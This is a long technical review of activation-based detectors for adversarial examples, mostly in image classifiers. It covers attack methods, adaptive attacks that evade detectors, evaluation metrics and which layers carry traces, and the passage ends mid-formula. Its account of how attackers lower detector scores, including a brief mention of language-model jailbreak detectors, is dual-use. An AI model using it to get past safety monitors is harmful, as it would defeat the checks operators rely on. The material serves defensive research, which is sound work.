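# Adversarial robustness of detectors that use intermediate-layer activations

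## What is an activation-based detector, and what counts as an attack on it?

An attacker can change a picture of a dog so slightly that a human notices nothing, and a neural network that is otherwise very accurate will label it a truck. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and for more than a decade they have tried to train networks that classify them correctly. An activation-based detector reads the numbers that the network computes before it outputs a label, called activations, and flags inputs for which they look unusual. It doesn't try to work out the right label. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, but researchers also build such detectors for language models, to catch jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model give output it was trained to refuse).

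### Layers and activations

Take a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. An image enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and passes through a chain of layers. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, write a single layer as

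Fⁱ(x) = ReLU(Aⁱ · Fⁱ⁻¹(x) + bⁱ)

Layer i multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU step). The results are the layer's activations for the input image. The last layer outputs ten numbers, one per class, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The most probable class is the network's label.

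Layers near the input are called shallow, and layers near the output are called deep. In image networks, shallow layers tend to respond to local detail such as edges, colour contrasts and texture. Deeper activations depend on larger patches of the image and tend to reflect what the image shows, which is why several detectors use the last hidden layer. Deep layers also lose information about where things are in the image. The 32-layer network that Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) used in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* reduces its spatial resolution in stages and then averages over all positions.

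To build their detector, they trained the classifier as usual, froze its weights, and attached a small second network at one layer. This network takes that layer's activations as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it on 45,000 clean training images and an attacked copy of each. Other detectors are much simpler. Some are probes, which are small, usually linear classifiers trained on activations. Others need no attacked images, because they only measure how far an input's activations lie from those of clean images with the same label.

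### Adversarial examples and the budget

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition of an adversarial attack. For an image x with correct class c*, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c* and ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ε is the perturbation budget, and p determines which norm measures the size of δ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is Euclidean length, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong class the network should output.

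The most common setting for CIFAR-10 is L∞ with ε = 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to 8 in either direction. Budgets in different norms can't be compared directly. With colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74. This is more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses for the same images.

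Real attackers don't have to stay within a small-norm budget. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover or remove the sign. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, agree that small-norm budgets match real threats badly. They keep these budgets because the definition is precise enough to test, and because a network that fails under tiny perturbations will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones.

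Researchers still disagree about why such small changes work. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed one explanation, which Metzen and colleagues summarise: the changes add up. For example, if a first-layer unit has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 (an invented figure), and the attacker moves every input value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's sum shifts by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and shift the sum by about 0.02. Critics replied that the unit's ordinary response also grows with the number of inputs. In Salvatore and colleagues' geometric account, the images that a standard network confidently assigns to a class spread out in nearly all of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of that class spread out in roughly 20, so every image has some wrong class close by.

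### How an attacker finds one

Training a network means computing how its error changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to lower the error. An attacker who has a copy of the network uses the same method, but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the error changes with each colour value in the image. The resulting gradient shows whether to increase or decrease each value to raise the error.

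The one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the whole budget ε in that direction. An iterated attack takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving the image back within the budget if a step exceeds it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at very similar error values, which suggested to them that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Carlini and Wagner use a different iterated attack, which has no fixed budget and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the label they want.

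A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no adversarial example exists within the budget. Researchers can't check every point in the budget, so they run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may be found later. For an ordinary network, the bound is already zero. The standard classifier in their experiments labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly and none of them under attack at 8/255.

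### Adversarial training

The main alternative to detection is to train the classifier on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem,

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, L for the error on an image x with label y, and E for the average over images. At each training step, PGD finds a perturbation that makes the error large, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the error on that perturbed image small. The choice of attack matters a good deal. Networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. With PGD in the loop, the CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack, whereas the same architecture with ordinary training got 95.2% on clean images. Progress since then has been real but slow. The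 most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey by Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, which covers leaderboard entries up to 2024, has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so an attacker can still flip the label on about 18 of every 100 images. Across the CIFAR-10 models at this budget for which Bunzel could find a comparable ordinary network, adversarial training cost 7.6 points of clean accuracy on average.

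### Why detect instead

Carlini and Wagner observed that by 2017, researchers had turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples because they could not get networks to classify them correctly. Most people in the field thought detection was the easier task, according to Tramèr (2021), who disputes that view in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A detector like the one above is also practical because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, so an operator can add it to a network already in use without retraining. However, it still reduces accuracy on clean inputs by wrongly flagging some of them as adversarial.

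A detector's flag is only useful if the system can do something other than act on the flagged input. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a partly autonomous machine could switch off its autonomous mode and call for a human, warning that someone may be manipulating it, and that a face recognition system could ask a person to verify an identity. Serban and colleagues give the example of a bank whose employees double-check an algorithm's credit decisions, so the overall system can be safe even if the algorithm is quite fragile. A flag would be much less useful in a car moving at speed with no attentive driver, because the car has no such fallback.

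### What the attacker must achieve, and what the attacker knows

An attack on a classifier with a detector must cause a misclassification without being flagged. Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that outputs either a class or a rejection. For a clean image with label y, the attack succeeds if some input within distance ε gets an output that is neither y nor a rejection. A misclassified image that is flagged is a failed attack, and so is an unflagged image that keeps its correct label. The second case is easy to overlook when scoring a detector, because an attacker can evade the detector alone by changing nothing. For this reason, when Metzen and colleagues tested attacks aimed at both networks, they excluded attacked images that the classifier still got right. Tramèr also counts the rejection of a clean image as an error, because a system that rejects everything would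 otherwise be perfectly robust.

The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attack (called "static" or "zero-knowledge" in some papers) targets the classifier alone, as if no detector existed. An adaptive attack ("dynamic" in some papers) targets the classifier and detector together, usually by optimising one objective that combines the two. A black-box attacker cannot see the weights and must rely on queries, which may return probabilities or only labels, or on a substitute model. Substitutes work because adversarial examples often transfer, so an image prepared against one network frequently causes errors in another. An attack can be both black-box and adaptive, since the first term describes the attacker's access and the second describes the attacker's aim. Carlini and Wagner test this combination. Their attacker knows how the defender trained the detector,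 trains a similar one on separate data, attacks that one, and then tries the resulting images on the real system.

Metzen and colleagues call an attacker who has the detector's weights the worst case, and note that a system often has to show users its classifications but can keep the detector's output private. Carlini and colleagues borrow a principle from cryptography and argue that a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows how it works, with only those things kept secret that are easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a trained detector probably doesn't, at least when an attacker can watch which inputs it rejects. They regard resistance to oblivious attacks, in which the attacker is unaware of the detector, as a bare minimum that isn't evidence of resistance to stronger attacks. They also report that Carlini and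 Wagner regret not making this explicit in 2017, because other researchers had cited their paper to justify testing only against unaware attackers.

A black-box attack sometimes beats a detector that withstands an attacker with full access, although in principle more knowledge can only help an attacker. This can happen when a defence scrambles the gradients that the full-access attacker's optimiser depends on. The optimiser then fails to find adversarial examples that do exist, while images prepared on a substitute network evade the detector. Scrambling gradients in this way is called gradient masking, and Carlini and colleagues treat a black-box attack that beats a full-access one as strong evidence of it.

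### Measuring a detector

Most detectors output a score and flag any input whose score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. The detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of attacked inputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that are flagged. Metzen and colleagues instead report accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half attacked, where guessing gives 50%. Carlini and Wagner object that accuracy leaves out too much. On such a set, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has 60% accuracy, but so does one that catches every attack and flags 80% of clean images, which is too many for practical use.

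AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But the area averages over thresholds that no operator would use, so Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate. In their tests on CIFAR-10, two detectors that work from the image itself flagged 40% of clean images when set to detect 70% of attacked ones, and Carlini and Wagner considered that false positive rate enough to count the detectors as failures.

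Even a 1% false positive rate can be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives a million images a day, 100 of which are attacks, and that its detector catches 90% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. If clean and attacked scores follow two bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.995, which would be an excellent result in a paper. But each day the detector flags 90 attacks and 9,999 clean images, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked images, about 99% of its flags would be real at the same threshold. The operator can raise the threshold until only one clean image in 10,000 is flagged, but under the same assumption the detector then catches about 46 of the 100 attacks and still raises about 100 false alarms. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much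 harm a missed attack does and who has to review the flags. Carlini and colleagues make a related point that where attacks are very rare and errors on them do little harm, any loss of accuracy on clean inputs may be unacceptable.

These numbers also depend on which attack produced the test images. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and modifies inputs to lower their detector scores into the range of clean inputs. A detector with an AUROC of 0.995 against oblivious attacks can therefore still miss nearly all adaptive ones.

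## Where in a network does an adversarial input leave traces?

Published measurements seem to conflict on which layers an activation-based detector should read. Some researchers report that attacked images look abnormal in shallow layers but closely resemble clean images of the wrong class in deep layers. Others report that an attack barely changes shallow activations but sharply changes deep ones. Most of this conflict arises because the first group compares an attacked image with clean images that the network gives the same label, while the second compares it with its own clean version.

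### Drift and atypicality

Write zₖ(x) for the activations at layer k when the network processes image x, and x′ for the attacked version of x. Drift is the distance between the two sets of activations:

driftₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖ / Nₖ

Nₖ is the average distance between the activations of two different clean images at layer k. Dividing by Nₖ keeps layers from seeming to drift more just because they have many or large activations. A drift of 1 means that the attack has moved the image's activations as far from the original's as an unrelated image's activations typically are. *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (Steinberg and Munro, 2022) uses this definition.

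Atypicality depends on the label ŷ that the network gives the attacked image. If μₖ(ŷ) is the mean activation at layer k over clean images with that label, and σₖ(ŷ) is their typical distance from the mean, a simple version is

atypicalityₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − μₖ(ŷ)‖ / σₖ(ŷ)

More elaborate versions fit a probability model p to the clean activations for each label and score the input x′ by −log p(zₖ(x′) | ŷ), which is large when its activations are improbable for the predicted label ŷ.

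A detector can compute atypicality from the incoming image, the network's label for it, and statistics collected beforehand from clean images. It can't compute drift, because it never receives the clean original, and an operator who had the original could classify that instead. Researchers can measure drift only because they make the attacked images themselves. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measures drift on pairs of clean and attacked images to motivate its detector, then builds scores that can be computed from a single image.

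An image can have low drift and high atypicality at one layer, and the reverse at another. In this invented example, each layer outputs a single number. At both a shallow and a deep layer, clean cat images cluster around 0 and clean dog images around 10, each with a spread of 1. An attacker takes a cat image whose activation is exactly 0 at both layers and alters it so that the network labels it "dog".

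| Layer | Activation of the attacked cat | Drift (not divided by Nₖ) | Atypicality for the label "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Deep | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The attack barely changes the shallow activation, which is why that activation is so unusual for a dog. It changes the deep activation much more, but moves it into the normal range for clean dogs. A detector therefore has no basis for flagging a deep activation of 9.5, even though choosing a layer by drift alone would favor the deep one.

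The example favors the detector by separating cats from dogs equally well at both layers. Real shallow activations respond mostly to edges and texture, and cats and dogs share many of these. If the shallow spread were 10 instead of 1, the attacked cat's atypicality would fall from 9.5 to 0.95, well within the normal range for dogs. So a detector can use the shallow mismatch only if its model of shallow activations can tell cats from dogs, and a mean and a spread are rarely enough for that.

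### How drift grows with depth

Steinberg and Munro trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked the 9,267 test images that it labelled correctly. They measured drift at ten points between the input pixels and the final label. Two of their attacks, the one-step fast gradient sign method and an iterated version of it, changed each colour value by at most 3 out of 255. The third, Carlini and Wagner's, searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network. The one-step attack succeeded on 83.20% of the images, the iterated one on 99.71% and Carlini and Wagner's on all of them. For each attack, average drift across the successful cases mostly increased with depth, but it fell at the ten raw class scores.

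The drift built up most smoothly under the iterated attack. Under the one-step attack, it jumped between the raw class scores and the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the intermediate activations least, and its jump came at the end, between the probabilities and the label. That makes sense because the attack is designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so the wrong class needs to be only slightly ahead.

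Yun and colleagues examined how evenly drift grows. At each layer, they divided the squared difference between clean and attacked activations by the number of activations, then took the ratio of this value to the previous layer's. If the values at five successive layers were 0.010, 0.012, 0.013, 0.200 and 0.250 (invented figures), the ratios would be about 1.2, 1.1, 15.4 and 1.3, and the third would account for 81% of their sum. Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, the largest ratio accounted for 70% of the sum on average. As a control, which Steinberg and Munro's experiment lacks, they used harmless image transformations to set an upper limit for each layer transition. Only 3.6% of the harmlessly transformed images exceeded the limit at any transition, compared with 87.5% of the attacked ones. The attacker's optimiser has therefore found one of the unusual directions in which a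 small change to the input grows like this.

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, give the theoretical reason to expect a perturbation to grow as it passes through the layers. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and in practice they take this factor to be greater than 1 at each layer. The factors can multiply, so ten layers that each stretch a difference by 1.5 would stretch it about 58-fold. But a Lipschitz constant is an upper bound, so it allows for large growth in the worst case but doesn't show how an ordinary perturbation behaves.

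The drift is also usually towards a wrong class. In *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019) attacked images of handwritten digits and found each one's nearest clean neighbour at four layers of VGG16, a 16-layer network. Under the one-step attack, the neighbour belonged to the correct class for 69.19% of images at layer 4, 44.51% at layer 7, 26.35% at layer 10 and 23.29% at layer 13. For clean images, the share stayed above 95% at all four layers. The allowed perturbation was very large, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which probably explains why so many attacked images already had a wrong neighbour at layer 4.

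In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar path on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Their ResNet-20 variant labelled only 4.91% of attacked images correctly. A vote among three early-to-middle blocks, each choosing the class whose average activations were most similar to the image's, recovered the correct class for 44.17%. The vote was part of a procedure that first tried to sort attacked images from clean ones, and that procedure reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.03% to 82.77%. The original class of many attacked images can therefore still be recovered partway through the network, because the attack was aimed only at the final output and not at removing the class from earlier layers.

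*Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) traces an adversarial picture of a panda that a network labels a monkey. An expert who compared its activations with those of clean images found that the perturbation had disturbed the outline of the panda's ear, so the units that normally respond to the ear did not. Elsewhere, the perturbation had produced a dark strip between two lighter patches, which resembled a monkey's nose and cheeks. At some depth, the attacked panda's path through the network merged with that of a real monkey.

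Concept probes show a similar delay. In an informal experiment on CLIP, an image model trained with captions, an attack on a picture of a lemon gradually shifted the classifier's output from "lemon" to "tomato". At the last layer, the output of a "sphere" probe rose and that of an "ovaloid" probe fell, while the "sphere" probes at the first and middle layers did not change. This is the weakest evidence in this section because it follows single images. The shape probes were also less accurate in early layers even before the attack, so they could have stayed flat for unrelated reasons.

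### How closely deep activations can match the wrong class

An attacker can aim at the activations directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start from a source image x and a guide image g of another class, and look for an image x′ that minimises

‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(g)‖²  subject to  ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

The adversarial image must stay within δ of the source image in every colour value, while its activations at layer k move as close as possible to those of the guide image. When δ is 10 out of 255, the changes are almost invisible and the guide image can't be recognised in them.

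Sabour and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, targeting the deep layer FC7. The objective doesn't use labels, but the network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never to the source's class. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours at FC7. The researchers also fitted a probability model to natural images near the guide and found that the altered images matched it well. A detector that uses only FC7 activations would therefore have very little information for telling altered images from natural ones.

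In the same tests, images from ordinary attacks, which aim at a wrong label, lay further from their nearest neighbours than natural images do, and the model fitted around those neighbours described them badly. So attacked images do not always closely resemble the wrong class in deep layers. An attacker can produce a very close resemblance, but ordinary attacks are not designed to do so and often don't.

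The two kinds of attack also differ in how much of the source image's activity survives. Sabour and colleagues took all units that were active for the source or the altered image, and counted the share active for both:

| Layer of CaffeNet | Attack on activations | Ordinary label attack |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 33% | 70% |
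| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

Even when an attacker replaces nearly everything at FC7, most of the first layer's activity carries over from the source.

Matching the guide at a shallow layer is much harder. With a budget of 10 out of 255 and FC7 as the target, Sabour and colleagues removed about 88% of the distance between source and guide. With the same budget at the second convolutional layer, they removed only 34%, and a budget of 25 raised that to 55%. This is the comparison's best argument for defenders to use shallow layers, because the pixel budget also limits changes in the first few layers quite tightly. However, an attacker can evade a detector just by bringing its score below the threshold, which may take much less than reproducing a guide image.

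Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested detection at different depths of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They projected onto two dimensions the activations of clean cat images, clean dog images, and cat images attacked so that the network would classify them as dogs. For the input and two convolutional layers, they passed the data through a learned model of clean images before projecting it. At the first convolutional layer, the attacked cats still lay among the clean cats. At the eleventh convolutional layer, they lay between the clean cats and the clean dogs, and at the last hidden layer some were very close to the clean dogs.

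Their detectors model the clean data separately for each predicted label. For the pixels and the first layer, they use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates imitation data and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish it from real data. Here the discriminator also estimates the class, and an input is suspicious if the discriminator classifies it as fake or gives the predicted label a low probability. For the last hidden layer, they tested two older methods, one that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and one that estimates density from nearby clean examples. They report the area under the ROC curve for false positive rates up to 20%. Dividing that area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over the range, which is 10% for random guessing.

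| What the detector reads | Carlini–Wagner, high confidence | Carlini–Wagner, low confidence | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (GAN) | 94% | 95% | 91% |
| First convolutional layer (GAN) | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Last hidden layer (bell-shaped model) | 52% | 56% | 89% |
| Last hidden layer (density estimate) | 27% | 29% | 82% |

The shallow detectors do far better against Carlini and Wagner's attack, but depth makes little difference against the one-step attack. Wang and colleagues conclude that features near the output are less useful, but their comparison changes the model along with the layer. Part of the gap could arise because a GAN is much more flexible than a bell-shaped distribution. Their clean test set also contains only images that the classifier labels correctly, so the false positive rates are probably lower than they would be in use. An unaltered image of a cat that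 the network mistakes for a dog has the same mismatch between shallow activations and label as an attacked one, so a detector that works well on attacked images of cats would probably flag it.

### Two kinds of shallow trace

The claim that an attacked image looks abnormal in shallow layers can mean two things. The perturbation may produce activations that are rare in clean images of any class, for example by adding a faint high-frequency pattern to a patch of sky. A detector can look for these unusual low-level statistics without using the network's label. Alternatively, the shallow activations may be ordinary for a cat and suspicious only because they disagree with the network's final label, "dog".

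The cat in the numerical example shows only disagreement. Suppose the shallow layer also outputs a second number, which lies between −1 and 1 for nearly all clean images, and the attack pushes it to 6. The cat now has unusual statistics as well, and a detector could flag it without comparing it to dogs. The detector would also flag a perturbed cat that the network still labels "cat", because the second number doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeded, whereas disagreement appears only when the label changes.

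The GAN detector's score adds the discriminator's estimate that the input is real, which doesn't depend on the class, to its estimated probability for the predicted label. Wang and colleagues don't separate the contributions of these two terms, but another of their results suggests that much of the detection comes from disagreement between the discriminator and the network about the label. After flagging an image, they discarded the network's label and took the discriminator's most probable remaining class. For high-confidence attacks on CIFAR-10, this gave the correct class for 84% of flagged images when the GAN modelled the pixels, and for 79% when it modelled the first layer. The discriminator is in effect a second classifier, trained on the same images and not targeted by the attack, so a detector of this kind is presumably only as hard to fool as its second classifier.

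In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) found that clean and attacked activations in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, already had noticeably different distributions after the first block of layers. They collected activations at 100 random positions in each of 1,000 images, regardless of predicted label, and projected them onto two dimensions. Three projection methods gave consistent results.

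Siddiqui and Breuel mainly studied where the vulnerability originates. They divided ResNet and VGG networks into six modules, reset some of them to random weights, and retrained only those. Retraining the early modules of an ordinary network on attacked images made it considerably more robust, while retraining only the late ones did not. Conversely, retraining the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness. When they went layer by layer through a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the first layer gave the largest gain in robustness, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers.

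They infer that retraining the early layers is both necessary and sufficient. Their own ImageNet results are less clear-cut, since retraining the first modules wasn't enough and the middle ones mattered too. The results also don't show that detectors should read early layers, because the experiment tests whether late layers can recover the right label from what early layers pass on. A detector has the easier job of noticing that something is wrong, which may be possible from late layers even when they can't recover the right label.

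### Evidence for reading deep layers

Siddiqui and Breuel's projections show this. The difference between clean and attacked activations grew with depth, and after the fourth and last block the two hardly overlapped. This held even for positions that probably showed only background. Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that attacked images produce combinations of high-level features that clean images don't, and so don't imitate clean images at all. That is hard to reconcile with attacked images of cats ending up among clean images of dogs.

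Wójcik and colleagues also found that deep layers were usually the most useful for detection. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on clean images' activations at the end of each block. Because an autoencoder reconstructs familiar data well, a large reconstruction error indicates activations unlike those of clean images. They combined this error with a measure of how unusual the compressed version was, and used a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to find which layers contributed most to detection. The last two blocks contributed most for four of the five attacks, including Carlini and Wagner's and a 100-step PGD, but an early block contributed most for the one-step attack.

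The autoencoders were trained on clean images of all classes together, without using the predicted label. Suppose an attack makes the network label a cat as a dog. At a shallow layer, where the image still looks like a cat, the reconstruction error is low because the autoencoder has seen many cats. The method therefore detects unusual statistics but misses disagreement with the predicted label, which Wang and colleagues rely on in shallow layers. Wójcik and colleagues offer a similar explanation, writing that sophisticated attacks keep activations within the range of clean data for several layers. The two results are compatible if the attacked cat's activations are ordinary for clean images in general and unusual only for dogs.

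Adversarial inputs do leave traces in deep layers, but the strength of those traces varies with the attack and the network. When Wójcik and colleagues trained a detector on clean images alone, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 was 0.97 for the one-step attack, 0.95 for the iterated one, 0.77 for 100-step PGD and 0.74 for Carlini and Wagner's. With a DenseNet, the detector did better on PGD (0.94) than on the one-step attack (0.78). Training on examples of the attack to be detected raised all of these scores to between 0.95 and 1.00, but this requires the defender to know the attack in advance.

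### Why attack type and confidence matter

Atypicality in deep layers may fall and then rise again as an attack gets stronger, which would explain some of the remaining disagreement about those layers. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network outputs "dog" for any deep activation above 5. An attacker who stops just past the boundary, at 5.5, leaves an atypicality of 4.5. One who continues to 9.5 leaves only 0.5. An attacker who keeps raising the classifier's error may end up at 16, further from the cats than any real dog, where atypicality rises to 6. Drift increases throughout, from 5.5 to 9.5 to 16. This is an interpretation, and nobody has measured the whole curve in one experiment, but it fits several results that otherwise look contradictory.

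Attacks that use their whole budget to maximise error can be expected to change the input more than misclassification requires. When Wójcik and colleagues raised the budget step by step to twice its usual size, the attacked activations moved steadily away from the clean data in most settings. Siddiqui and Breuel also used attacks of this type, which may be why they found so little overlap after the last block. Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to keep the change small, and on CIFAR-10 Wang and colleagues' deep-layer detectors do much worse against it than against the one-step attack. Wójcik and colleagues' results only partly follow this pattern. With DenseNet, their detector trained on clean images did worst against DeepFool, which also looks for a small perturbation, and next worst against Carlini and Wagner's attack. With ResNet, however, it did worst against PGD on two of the three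 datasets.

Evidence on the effect of attack confidence is more limited. Wang and colleagues tested low-confidence attacks, in which the wrong class has only a slightly higher probability than any other, and high-confidence attacks, in which its probability is above 90%. On CIFAR-10, deep-layer detectors did 2 to 4 percentage points worse against high-confidence attacks, as expected from the example. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the bell-shaped model did slightly better against high-confidence attacks. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) reports a clearer relationship for MobileNet, a compact network. At layers where the attack reached higher confidence, the attacked activations were closer to clean ones and the detector performed worse.

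The one-step attack changes every colour value by the maximum allowed, which leaves a good deal of unnecessary noise in the first layers and makes the attack easier for a shallow detector to catch. More careful attacks leave less noise, and they can also make an image's activations resemble the wrong class at an earlier layer. In Asadi and colleagues' experiment with digits, 44.51% of images under the one-step attack still had a nearest neighbour of the right class at layer 7, but only 18.45% did under PGD. A detector tested only on one-step attacks may therefore succeed because of noise that a better attack wouldn't produce.

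### How far the pattern generalises

The best supported of these claims is that drift grows with depth. It holds across several attacks, datasets and convolutional networks, and the control with harmless transformations makes it unlikely to be just an effect of how researchers scale the layers. Sabour and colleagues could make an image's activations at FC7 resemble those of another image even in a network with random weights, which suggests that the architecture is partly responsible for the resemblance. They had less success with hand-drawn characters and low-resolution images, some of which needed changes large enough to make traces of the guide image visible.

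The advantage of shallow layers for detection is less well established. It doesn't appear on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. There, Wang and colleagues' density estimate at the last hidden layer detected 94 to 95% of adversarial inputs on average, about the same as their GAN at the first layer. Detection at shallow layers is also more sensitive to ordinary noise. In the MobileNet study, adding noise made detection noticeably worse at the shallower of the layers tested but left it stable at a deeper one. An operator with poor cameras might reasonably prefer the deeper layer.

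Adversarial training changes the pattern again. In Siddiqui and Breuel's adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked activations had closely matching distributions at every block, down to the position of individual peaks. Attacks on these networks still succeed fairly often, and they infer that the successful ones turn one kind of normal activation into another. If that is right, detectors that look for unusual statistics should fail on the networks that are hardest to fool. Siddiqui and Breuel didn't run such detectors, and their plots don't take the predicted label into account, so there could still be a detectable mismatch between the shallow layers' activations and that label.

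Nearly all of these measurements come from image classifiers, most of them convolutional. Drift doesn't carry over directly to jailbreaks of language models, because a jailbreak prompt often has no clean original that differs from it only slightly. Apart from Sabour and colleagues' images, the attacks were oblivious, so the measurements cover traces that attackers weren't trying to hide. Wang and colleagues did try one attack that targeted both the classifier and their GAN detector on pixels. It needed a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone, but with no limit on perturbation size it evaded the detector on every image.

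## How do detectors combine shallow and deep layers?

A detector that reads several layers can check whether the activations at each layer are unusual, or whether the layers are inconsistent with each other. These checks can give opposite results. In the earlier numerical example, clean cats lie around 0 and clean dogs around 10 at both layers, each with a spread of 1, while the attacked cat lies at 0.5 in the shallow layer and 9.5 in the deep one. The first check misses the attacked cat because each value is normal for its layer, but the second catches it because no clean image has both values.

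Nearly all the main detection figures for the designs below come from oblivious attacks. Some of the papers also report adaptive attacks on their own detectors, and the detectors did much worse against these.

### Weighting a score from each layer

Kimin Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class at each layer. For layer ℓ they compute the mean activations μ of every class c over clean images, and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The matrix holds the variance of each activation and how strongly each pair varies together. The layer's score for an input x is

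M_ℓ(x) = max over c of −(f_ℓ(x̂) − μ_ℓ,c)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x̂) − μ_ℓ,c)

where f_ℓ gives the layer's activations. The quantity after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations lie from a class mean, given how clean activations normally vary. Suppose a layer has two activations, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them (invented figures). An input that raises both by 1 has a squared distance of about 1.05. An input that raises one by 1 and lowers the other by 1 is equally far away by ordinary distance, but its squared Mahalanobis distance is 20, because clean images rarely move the two in opposite directions.

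The x̂ in the formula is a slightly altered copy of the input. The detector finds the closest class, then moves every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction that brings the activations closer to that class's mean. This is the fast gradient sign method run in reverse. Designers use it because they expect clean inputs to move closer more easily than abnormal ones.

The detector then adds up the layers' scores, each multiplied by a weight α_ℓ. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) fits these weights by logistic regression on labelled clean and attacked images, so the defender needs examples of an attack even though the distributions come from clean images alone.

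This design detects unusual activations but can miss disagreement between layers. Each layer's score uses the distance to the closest class at that layer, and the regression receives only the distances, not which classes they refer to. If we ignore the small alteration, the attacked cat in the example has a squared distance of 0.25 from the cats at the shallow layer and 0.25 from the dogs at the deep one. The average squared distance for a clean image is 1, so the attacked cat looks more normal than most real cats and dogs.

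Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, also compute one number per layer and train a classifier on the results. Their number estimates how many dimensions the data around an input fill. In m dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the m-th power of its radius, so the rate at which clean neighbours appear with growing distance reveals m. With r₁ to r_k as the distances from the input to its k nearest clean neighbours, the estimate is

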